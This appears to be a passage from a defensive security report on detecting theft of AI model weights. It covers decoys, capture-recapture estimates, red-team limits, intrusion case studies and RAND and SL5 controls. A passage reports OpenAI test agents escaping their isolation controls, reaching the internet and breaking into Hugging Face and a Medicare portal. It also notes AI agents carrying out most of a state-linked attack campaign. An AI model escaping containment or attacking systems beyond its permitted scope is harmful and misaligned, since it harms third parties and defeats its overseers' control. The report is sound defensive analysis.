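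Vendors often turn the results into very high percentages. Techzine recounts that in 2022 SentinelOne reported 108 detections out of 109, while the average was about 75%. A year later, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting steps that their products had detected in any form. Some of those steps raised no alert and appeared only in recorded data, which a developer's staff may never look at.

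Sophos also announced 100% detection in the 2025 round and said it received the highest possible rating for 25 of 28 sub-steps (89%). After the 2024 round, Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned against trusting such claims. According to SecurityWeek, she said a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only favourable results, used settings unrealistic for a real network, or treated the evaluation as a contest.

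The evaluations are still useful for choosing between products, since a product that misses a published attack will probably miss it in the developer's network too. But a product that detects all 28 steps has not been tested on 28 independent intrusions, and the results don't cover the developer's own staff, its unmonitored machines or an attacker nobody has described yet.

### Decoys

Decoys, such as fake passwords, files or servers, raise few false alarms, which helps a team that would otherwise get thousands of them. CISA (2023) recommended fake service accounts to catch intruders who try to crack passwords.

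The federal agency's experience suggests that decoys could catch a careful intruder. CISA's team found an old file there with the names and passwords of several privileged accounts, and used at least two of the accounts to move through the network. If the file had held five accounts, one of them fake, and the team had picked two at random, it would have had a 40% chance of using the fake one. The team looked up what some of the accounts could do, so it might have been more likely to use a decoy with attractive permissions. An insider who knew which account was fake would have avoided it.

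The developer can measure a decoy's sensitivity by running exercises with teams that don't know where the decoys are and counting how many teams touch one. A decoy that nobody has touched in normal operation gives much less information, because there may have been no intruder, or the intruder may have had no reason to go near it.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend a newer kind of decoy, the "agent honeypot", which attracts autonomous attackers and records how they behave. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation in which AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect such agents to vary their behaviour more than human attackers do and to blend in with legitimate agents on the same network.

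They also say that almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave, and they want operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on them. For now, a developer would have to measure how often agents fall for decoys in its own network. Decoys on the open internet would mostly record attackers who scan for any weak target, and those attackers may behave very differently from agents sent to steal one company's weights.

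### Searching old records after a tip

If an organisation searches its old records for a newly published sign of intrusion, such as the name of a malicious file, any new intrusion it finds is one its earlier detectors missed. Suppose the detectors had caught four intrusions in a campaign and a later search found six more. The detectors' sensitivity to that campaign was at most 40%, because the search may have missed some intrusions too.

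Two of CISA's exercises show how incomplete such searches can be. At the federal agency, the defenders identified one of the CISA team's tools and wrote rules to find others like it. The rules found several similar copies but none of the team's six other systems for controlling the machines it had taken over.

In the test described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA told the organisation that the team had entered through a remote-control program left over from an earlier security test. The staff then detected much of the team's activity on Linux machines and removed the team from all but four hosts. They detected little on the Windows machines and never found the team on some older machines that had no monitoring software. Without CISA's tip, they might have found much less.

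The federal agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, and CISA's team had changed the dates on some files, which led investigators to misjudge when the break-in happened.

### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the number of intrusions from two incomplete lists of them.

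Suppose the developer finds 30 intrusions itself and outsiders report 20, of which 6 are on both lists. The developer found 6 of the outsiders' 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all intrusions, the total is

30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The two lists contain 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different intrusions, so an estimated 56 remain unknown. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six shared cases. A 95% interval for 6 out of 20 runs from about 12% to 54%, which puts the total between about 55 and 250.

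The larger problem is that the method assumes every intrusion is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Spies violate the first assumption because some of their intrusions are harder to find than others. Suppose there were another 100 intrusions that neither the developer nor outsiders could find. The two lists would still contain 30 and 20 intrusions, with 6 on both, so the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 200.

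The estimate is also too low if the stealthy intrusions are merely hard to find. Suppose each list independently catches 50% of 100 noisy intrusions and 10% of 100 quiet ones:

| | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 noisy intrusions | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 quiet intrusions | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 26 |

The estimate is 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138, instead of 200. Noisy intrusions tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

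The estimate can also be too high. If the developer evicts an intruder within a day, outsiders may never notice the intrusion, which shrinks the overlap between the two lists and raises the estimate. The developer should also record who found each intrusion first, because the overlap can't be used for the estimate if the developer's list includes intrusions it learned of only from outsiders.

A single developer may have too few intrusions for this method. If the developer found two intrusions, outsiders reported one, and no intrusion was on both lists, the formula would divide by zero. Several developers could pool their lists if they were willing to share them.

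Planted intrusions can replace the second list. If detectors catch 6 of 20 planted intrusions and 12 real ones in the same period, their estimated sensitivity is 30%, which implies about 40 real intrusions. If they catch no real ones, the estimate is zero whatever the sensitivity, which is little help, but it is still possible to calculate an upper limit. At a sensitivity of 30%, catching none in a year is compatible at 95% confidence with an average of up to 10 intrusions a year.

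### Can a test team stand in for a state?

A test team less skilled than a state's hackers can still show that the developer's detection is poor. CISA's teams mostly used known methods, such as deceptive emails, default passwords and credentials that employees had left in files. If the developer misses a team like that, it would probably miss a leading intelligence agency too. Catching the team is much weaker evidence that the developer would catch the agency, which has more people, more time and methods the team lacks.

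An OC4 group on RAND's scale has a year for its operation. CISA's exercises for critical infrastructure lasted about three months, and the 2022 team was still working on a plausible plan for reaching its first target when the exercise ended. A state could have continued, and it could also bribe an employee or tamper with a supplier's software, which a test team usually can't do for legal reasons.

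Defenders may also do well in a test because they know the testers' methods. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that used particular methods, and CISA found that a new attacker with new methods evaded nearly all their detections. Catching an internal team 30 times out of 30 might therefore mainly show that the defenders had learned its habits. The developer should change teams regularly and keep some attack methods secret from the people who write its detection rules.

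AI agents could make larger samples affordable. The UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues report. The institute cautioned that it had shown this only for small, weakly defended networks. The developer would still have to measure how often its own defenders notice the agents.

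With such agents, a developer could run hundreds of exercises in copies of its network. But 300 runs with one model may repeat the same few strategies, so they wouldn't justify the 1% limit in the earlier table. Using several models with different instructions and tools would help. Even if an agent attacks a test network without causing damage, it needs careful containment before anyone runs it near real weights.

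No frontier developer appears to have published how often its security team catches testers who imitate state hackers. The closest public evidence is the laboratory work on replaying model answers by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, which covers only one way of getting data out of a network. Developers have good reason to withhold details, because a list of missed attacks would help a thief, but they could show the results to their boards, insurers or governments.

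### What a budget holder should ask for

Instead of one coverage percentage, the person who approves the security budget should ask for the number of tests, the number caught and the number stopped in time, separately for each class of attacker. A report from the invented developer might look like this:

| Attacker the team imitated | Exercises | Caught | Stopped before a full copy left | Sensitivity, 95% interval |
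|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional (OC2) | 40 | 38 | 36 | 83–99% |
| Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 46–88% |
| Leading state group (OC4) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4–78% |
| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | 0 | – | – | 0–100% |

The developer could truthfully report catching 54 of 66 test intruders, or 82%, but that figure mostly reflects the 40 easiest exercises. Running more of those would raise the percentage even if the developer got no better at detecting intrusions by states.

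The intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that a real OC4 group is better than the team imitating it, so the budget holder should be especially wary of the upper end of the OC4 row.

The table can still help with a spending decision. After $448 million of prevention, the developer's expected loss is $548 million a year. Suppose all of that comes from OC4 groups. The team stopped one theft out of six (95% interval 0.4% to 64%), so detection could be saving anywhere from $2 million to $351 million a year. If the team instead stopped 5 out of 30, the same proportion, the range would narrow to between $31 million and $190 million. Thirty exercises would then be enough to justify a detection programme that costs $25 million a year, because even the low end of the range exceeds that cost, which is not true with six.

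The budget holder should also ask how many false alarms the detectors raised at the settings used in the exercises, because a team can catch more test intruders by accepting more alarms than it could handle on an ordinary day. The report should list any machines and outgoing connections that the exercises left out, and give the date of each exercise, since a result from before a major change in software or staff may no longer apply.

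## Case reports: how long-hidden intrusions came to light

After a staged break-in, the testers tell the defenders what they missed, but the victims of real spies have to find out some other way. In each of the two best-documented cases, one organisation investigated a small oddity, and most of the other victims knew nothing until someone told them.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service spied on American agencies and companies through a backdoor in Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The official account is *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The intruders were inside SolarWinds by January 2019. They first inserted test code, then began adding the backdoor in February 2020, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in updates.

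The backdoor lay dormant on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then contacted its operators, who chose which customers to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the intruders then compromised fewer than 100. A White House official said the victims included nine federal agencies.

Nobody has established how the intruders first got into SolarWinds. Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers for the company, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that investigators had three possible explanations: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing against a login system open to the internet, or a password stolen through a deceptive email or a compromised website. The investigators lacked data from that period, so they couldn't tell which was right or rule out earlier access. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021)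 reports that people had at first dated the break-in to October 2019. Moving that date back lengthened the known stay from about 14 months to about 23, and the true figure may be higher.

FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, made the discovery. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November 2020 an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye checked anyway and found that the employee hadn't registered the second phone. According to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*, the intruders had already been in the network for several months.

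Over the following weeks, more than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case. When they had exhausted nearly every other lead, they took the SolarWinds software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds about it on December 12.

Login codes are a prevention measure, but here they also led to detection, because the intruders triggered an alert when they registered their own phone. A developer that counts only the logins these codes block will undervalue them.

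FireEye detected the intrusion only after the intruders had copied the tools it used to test its customers' defences. FireEye knew what they had taken, so it published more than 500 countermeasures, and by February 2021 its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, had seen no sign of anyone using the tools. Late detection still helped FireEye, but it would help an AI developer less, because a developer can't publish a countermeasure that makes stolen weights useless.

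*SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, by Schneier, cites Wired's reporting that the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion, but didn't recognise what it had found. Senator Mark Warner was therefore not quite right when he said, as quoted in The Washington Times (2021), that neither the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity enterprise nor anyone else had detected the attack before FireEye. Another sensor would have made little difference to the department, but an investigator with the time and skill to take Orion apart might have exposed the campaign six months sooner.

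SolarWinds told the Senate that the standard tests for official product certification would probably have missed the backdoor, because they don't involve deep penetration testing. SolarWinds would have done better to rebuild each update on a separate system and compare the two versions. Customers could also have blocked their Orion servers from contacting unfamiliar addresses, since the intruders needed that connection to control the backdoor.

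Better records would have helped agencies investigate afterwards. According to GAO, six of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA couldn't work out what had happened on their networks, and some agencies kept no logs. GAO also warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access. According to CISA's alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the intruders had probably used other ways in that remained unknown.

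### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators link to the Chinese government, read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US account. The group had a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in, and could use it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group open business and government mailboxes too.

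The group could therefore have read almost any mailbox in the service. It chose 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed signs of the intrusion on June 15, 2023. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an application opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices and took about ten days to realise that someone was forging authentication tokens.

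Microsoft still had its own copy of the key after the theft, just as a developer would still have its model weights, so nothing was missing. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably been in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It had no evidence that a dump containing the key existed, and it corrected the announcement only six months later, after repeated questions from the board.

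Storm-0558 had also been in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. No direct evidence connects that intrusion to the theft of the key, but if the group took the key then, the theft stayed hidden for about two years. The earliest known access in the email intrusion was in mid-May 2023, but Microsoft's standard 30-day logs reached back only about that far, so the intrusion may have started earlier.

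Weight theft differs from the Storm-0558 intrusion once the thief starts using what was stolen. Storm-0558 had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's systems, and CISA concluded that the group couldn't have read the emails without creating entries in the log that the State Department was monitoring. A state that runs stolen weights in its own data centre creates no such entries, so the victim may have to detect the copying rather than any later use.

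Replacing keys on schedule would have made the stolen key useless. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, a month before the earlier intrusion began. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. In the earlier calculations, resetting all passwords and keys costs the hypothetical developer $10 million. The risk of an outage could raise that cost considerably, so the developer should automate and rehearse resets before relying on them.

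Cancelling the key gave Microsoft an unexpected way to spot intruders. Its own systems no longer used the key, so anyone who tried it was an intruder, and the group kept trying. A developer could do the same by disabling retired passwords and keys but leaving them in place, with an alarm that goes off when one is tried. A forgotten program might occasionally set off an alarm, but other false alarms should be rare.

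The Commerce Department, which lacked the premium licence, had a much harder time. Microsoft told it on June 23 that the group had taken data two days earlier. Later records showed that the first access was on June 6. Microsoft then switched on the better logging but couldn't supply older records it had never collected.

### AI developers

The known cases at AI companies are smaller, and none of them is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state.

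In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public didn't find out until the New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, more than a year later. According to the newspaper, the hacker took details from the discussions but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI didn't inform the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Outsiders don't know how the hacker got in, how long the hacker had access or how OpenAI noticed, so they can't judge which spending would have prevented the breach.

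More is known about Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who used his access as an employee to copy confidential files about the company's AI data centres. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) dates the start of the theft to 2021, but the indictment puts the first uploads in May 2022. Over about a year, Ding pasted material into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection.

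In December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google discovered the earlier uploads only later that month, when it searched his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

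About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and that search. Blocking uploads to personal accounts might have stopped him early, and old logs let Google reconstruct what he had taken. An egress limit designed for terabytes of weights would not have helped, because a few thousand documents are far smaller than that. An engineer with access to the weights would find it harder to move them this way, but could still steal a design or an encryption key.

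Some spying leaves no trace in network logs. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* describes a New York Times investigation from late 2026 that drew on court records and interviews with more than 20 people. One Google AI engineer met a woman at a New York gym who said she came from a town near his own and shared his love of climbing. He turned down dinner, then met her again the next day near his hotel. He reported this to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy.

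A member of that team said suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. As with the dwell-time figures, the increase could mean more attempts or more employees reporting them. In this case the engineer himself detected the attempt, so it mattered that he knew where to report his suspicion and expected the company to take it seriously.

The same investigation covered an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by executives, and investigators reportedly found recordings of dozens of company meetings on his personal computer. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors said they had no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. Key4biz doesn't explain what led investigators to him. If the accusation is true, searching meeting rooms would have been more useful for detecting the device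 than any network sensor.

### OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Before the break-in, they got around the controls meant to isolate them, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet.

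*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's anomaly detection caught the attack, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On July 19, OpenAI identified an attack on its own software store and began cancelling the passwords and keys involved. It realised that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face, a day later, to cancel some that belonged to Hugging Face and learned that they were already cancelled.

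The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

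OpenAI took longer to learn of another incident. In June 2026 its agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, and OpenAI found out in August.

Neither incident was a theft by a state, and they show only how well OpenAI was monitoring its own systems' outgoing activity. This is still relevant because a weight thief might use the same outgoing connections. In the invented example, a thief could copy the weights in 20 days, well before an alarm that took two months. But visiting a website transfers far less data than copying terabytes, so a company could miss the visit and still notice the copying.

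### Following up small warnings

After an incident, investigators usually find a warning that someone ignored. The Justice Department had one in 2020, as did OpenAI in 2026, and Google at first accepted Ding's explanation. But nobody goes back to count the similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so these cases don't establish that a security team should pursue every alert to the end.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 5,000 alerts like FireEye's comes from an intruder, and that asking the employee about an alert costs $20. Finding one intruder then costs about $100,000, which is cheap. If FireEye had instead put 100 people on each alert for three weeks, at $5,000 per person per week, each investigation would have cost $1.5 million, and finding one intruder would have cost $7.5 billion. The developer therefore has to ask the employee first, but it also needs investigators in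 reserve for the rare alert that has no innocent explanation.

### Why these cases surfaced

The table lists each organisation separately because victims often first learned they might be compromised from another victim's discovery. Each time runs from the earliest known access to the day the organisation learned of it.

| Organisation | Time before it knew | What exposed the intrusion | Role of chance |
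|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | about 23 months | outsider (FireEye) | the intruders also attacked a firm able to take Orion apart |
| FireEye | several months | own alarm | the intruders registered a phone |
| State Department | 2 days to a month | own alarm | small; it had written a rule for this |
| Microsoft | about a month; perhaps two years for the key | outsider (State Department) | the group chose a customer with unusually good monitoring |
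| Commerce Department | 17 days | outsider (Microsoft) | another victim noticed first |
| OpenAI (forum) | not public | not public | not known |
| Google (Ding) | about 19 months | own alarm, then news of his start-up | he appeared in public |
| Hugging Face | a few days | own alarm | not known |
| OpenAI (its agents) | about nine days | outsider (Hugging Face), during its own inquiry | a question about cancelled credentials |

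The table, like the dwell-time statistics, leaves out intrusions that were never discovered and attacks that prevention stopped, so counting its rows can't show how well alarms or prevention work.

The selection also favours campaigns with many victims. Suppose each victim has a 5% chance of noticing, independently of the others. A campaign against 22 organisations, like the one using Microsoft's key, then has a 68% chance of discovery:

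1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68

If a broad campaign has about a 70% chance of becoming public and an operation against one developer has a 5% chance, then out of 10 broad campaigns and 100 single-developer operations run by states, the world would learn of about seven campaigns and five operations. Broad campaigns would make up more than half of the known cases but only 9% of the total. BRICKSTORM, the espionage campaign described earlier, also had many victims, but a state that wants one company's weights may need to attack only that company, or that company and a supplier.

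A single case can still prove that something is possible. SolarWinds shows that a state can stay inside a software company's network for almost two years, and the Microsoft case shows that attackers can obtain a secret from one of the world's largest technology companies without anyone finding out how. Cases can also show which control, such as retiring an old key, would have stopped a particular attack, but not how often that control would have worked against other attacks.

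The hypothetical developer needs an alarm within 15 days of the start of copying to leave five days for the response. Hugging Face and OpenAI both detected their intrusions within that time, but their intruders were AI agents in a test that went wrong. Among the victims of spies, only the State Department may have met the deadline. The Commerce Department missed it by two days, even though Microsoft warned it.

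## Expert judgement: what security standards and AI developers prescribe

A developer must choose its defences before knowing how a thief will attack, so it relies partly on the advice of people who have defended or attacked similar systems. Two groups have turned such advice into long lists of controls for protecting model weights. Both lists emphasise prevention, while the US government's rules for its own agencies are based on the concern that intruders will get in and stay.

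### RAND's measures

RAND consulted experts repeatedly as it drew up its lists. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each security level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds new ones. The table sorts the new measures using the earlier definitions of prevention and detection. "Both" includes measures that could serve either purpose, such as penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), larger security teams and compliance with general standards.

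| Level | New measures | Mainly prevention | Mainly detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 (crime syndicates, insiders) | 40 | 17 | 7 | 16 |
| SL4 (leading state groups) | 41 | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| SL5 (top-priority state operations) | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |

Prevention's share of the new measures rises from 43% at SL3 to 76% at SL5, while detection's falls from 18% to 6%. At SL3, a developer watches for unusual traffic, sweeps its premises for intruders and compares its software with a clean reference copy. At SL4, it isolates the weights, uses hardware to cap outgoing data and bans phones near the machines. The new detection measures at SL4 include sending logs over a one-way connection to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. At SL5, the only new measure that is mainly detection is frequently inspecting devices for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

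Others might sort the measures differently. RAND, using labels from a US government framework, classes 20% of the new measures at SL3, 22% at SL4 and 6% at SL5 as "Detect", partly because it counts penetration tests as detection. Under that classification, detection's share falls only at SL5.

An SL5 developer keeps everything from the lower levels, including detection. The number of measures also doesn't show how much they cost. For example, "eight independent security layers" is a single measure at SL5, up from four layers at SL4 and two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If a state had an even chance of defeating any one layer, it would get through eight independent layers only 0.4% of the time.

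The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which contributed most to security. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, and some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker. The lists are therefore a poor guide to what a developer with a limited budget should buy first.

### How tight an egress limit has to be

At SL4, RAND suggests limiting all continuous outgoing data to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year. For the invented developer's 2-terabyte file, the limit would be 100 gigabytes a year. The thief in the earlier example moved that much in a day, so a full copy would take 20 years instead of 20 days.

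But a thief may not need the full file. Many models still work reasonably well if each number is rounded to 4 bits, and part of a large model might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the file's size. The thief would then need only 200 gigabytes, which would take two years at the same limit. To make the theft take 20 years again, the developer would have to lower the limit to 10 gigabytes a year.

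SL5 limits the data leaving a completely isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month, including data on disks or paper. For a 2-terabyte model, this is looser than the SL4 limit of 5% of the model's size a year, and 200 gigabytes could leave in four months. The SL5 limit is stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes. Since SL5 includes the SL4 measures, a developer should use whichever limit is lower.

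A popular public service would be hard to run under limits this tight. At 17 bits per token, the 130 billion tokens a day mentioned earlier come to about 276 gigabytes, so the service would reach a 100-gigabyte limit in about nine hours. If each installation had its own limit, the service would need about 1,000 installations, and a thief who controlled several could combine the pieces of the weights taken from each. RAND acknowledged that serving customers from an SL5 system needs more research.

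### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by concentrating on models that a company uses internally, especially to automate AI research. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The protected network in the draft has no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights stay in isolated areas called *Weight Enclaves*, each in a single building. Only approved, signed software runs there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. This limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". According to the draft, it works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Larger amounts of data have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train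 one model across several sites.

The draft adapts 43 controls in ten families from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. Sorted in the same way as RAND's measures, they look like this:

| Family | Prevention | Detection | Both | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2 | 0 | 2 | two people approve sensitive operations |
| Configuration management | 1 | 0 | 0 | only approved software can use the weights |
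| Identification | 1 | 0 | 0 | AI chips prove their identity to each other |
| Physical protection | 2 | 0 | 1 | double doors stop people following others in |
| Programme management | 0 | 0 | 1 | a team looks for insider threats |
| Personnel | 3 | 0 | 0 | background checks |
| Acquisition | 4 | 0 | 1 | contracts require security features in chips |
| Supply chain | 5 | 1 | 3 | staff inspect hardware for tampering |
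| Communications | 9 | 0 | 2 | hardware limits outgoing data |
| System integrity | 2 | 1 | 2 | AI chips run only signed code |
| **Total** | **29** | **2** | **12** | |

About two-thirds of the 43 controls are mainly for prevention, and only two are mainly for detection. But Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare, and they say SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security standards. The draft refers to NIST's controls for monitoring systems and responding to incidents but doesn't count them among the 43. The table therefore isn't a recommended way to divide the budget.

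The draft also requires some detection outside the 43 controls. Rooms that hold protected information need intrusion alarms, and guards must respond within 5 minutes if the material is in the open or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. The draft sets no comparable deadline for responding to network alarms, although copying weights over a network would probably be easier than carrying them out of a guarded room.

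### Starting with what takes longest

One reason to start with prevention is the time it takes. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer can't add them to finished chips. Thiergart and colleagues say current AI chips fall short, partly because their makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Shielded facilities and staff vetting also take a long time to set up. A developer that waits until it urgently needs these protections may not get them in time, however much it spends.

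The SL5 Task Force wants a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, though *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. This is realistic only if the slowest work is already done. RAND generally recommends completing one level before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. But it says a developer that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures early.

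The invented developer can estimate what delay would cost. Suppose there is a 50% chance that in three years it will need both a secure facility and better monitoring. Suppose also that each would then save $274 million a year, half of the $548 million expected loss that remains after prevention. The facility takes three years to build, and the monitoring takes six months to install.

| If the developer starts only when the need is clear | Delay | Loss during the delay | Expected loss from waiting |
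|---|---|---|---|
| Secure facility | 3 years | $822 million | $411 million |
| Better monitoring | 6 months | $137 million | about $69 million |

Waiting costs six times as much for the facility, even though the two are equally useful once they are running. Still, building the facility now may not be worth it. If it costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of never being needed, building early wastes $500 million on average, more than the $411 million it saves. But if the developer could shorten the later delay from three years to one by spending $100 million on a site, designs and talks with chip makers, the shorter delay would save $274 million on average.

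The argument concerns which work to start first, so it doesn't settle how much of the total budget prevention should get. Some kinds of detection also need to start early. If the developer starts keeping logs in July, it can't pay later to find out what left its network in January. Experienced investigators may also be hard to find quickly. At SL4, RAND wants at least ten members of the security team to have hands-on experience with attackers at the level of capable states.

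### Assume breach

"Assume breach" is the doctrine that defenders should plan as if an intruder were already inside. "Zero trust" applies a similar idea to access by having a system check each user and device instead of trusting them because they are on the internal network.

The best argument for assuming a breach is that nobody can verify that prevention has worked, since a year without a detected breach is weak evidence that none occurred. Attackers may also know of flaws that defenders don't. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities reported over a decade, and it expects capable attackers to have several unreported ones at any time. A developer that doesn't look for intruders may never learn that its prevention has failed, and it will keep paying for measures that don't work.

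Attackers can still get into isolated systems. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, damaged equipment at Iran's nuclear site in Natanz. RAND cites a news report that the attackers set up front companies to get one mechanic into the site with a USB device, and that they attacked five suppliers first.

Supporters of prevention can reply that detection is no easier to verify and may come too late to stop the weights from being copied. Stuxnet shows that a state can get a small program into an isolated site, but someone stealing weights has to get a very large file out.

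Developers can also test some kinds of prevention directly. At SL4, RAND recommends running software that keeps trying to reach the internet from inside the protected system, and having people try to smuggle data out. If these attempts fail, that is some evidence that the isolation works, but only against the routes the testers thought of. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to account for outgoing data and look for hidden messages in it, even with a hardware limit in place.

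How much to spend on that monitoring depends on how likely the limit is to fail unnoticed. Suppose the limit stops every theft as long as it works. If there is a 5% chance that a thief can bypass it without anyone noticing, the invented developer's remaining expected loss is $27 million a year, so monitoring for a bypass can't be worth more than that. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is $274 million a year, and a large detection programme could be worthwhile.

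The two approaches overlap more than this debate suggests. RAND includes zero trust in its first four security levels, with stricter requirements at each. At SL3 it tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, but it responds mainly by reducing the number of ways to reach the weights. A developer can therefore assume a breach and still spend most of the budget on prevention.

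### The US government's logging rules

US government agencies must put part of this doctrine into practice. In May 2026, the director of the White House budget office warned in memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), that attackers can keep their access "undetected over a substantial period of time". Agencies must use logs to monitor their networks in real time, and must be able to use them to hunt for intruders and reconstruct what happened after a suspected break-in.

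The memorandum also reduces how much data agencies must keep. According to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*, the previous rules followed the SolarWinds attack and required 12 months of active storage plus 18 months of cheaper, slower storage. Vought wrote that keeping vast quantities of data without clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. He gave no figures, so a developer can't tell how much the extra logs had improved detection.

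Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. A year is slightly shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which the previous 30-month requirement would have covered. Keeping only the most useful records that long would cost a developer less than keeping everything.

The new rules are also inconsistent. An appendix lists six months of searchable logs as a minimum, but agencies only have to reach "Advanced", the third of four maturity levels, which requires three months; only the top level requires six.

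At the Advanced level, an agency must list at least 90% of its equipment in a central inventory and have the required logs for at least 90% of what it lists. An agency could therefore comply while having no usable logs from 19% of its equipment, possibly including appliances like those where the BRICKSTORM intruders hid. The rules also require automatic alerts but set no target for the share of real or staged intrusions an agency should catch.

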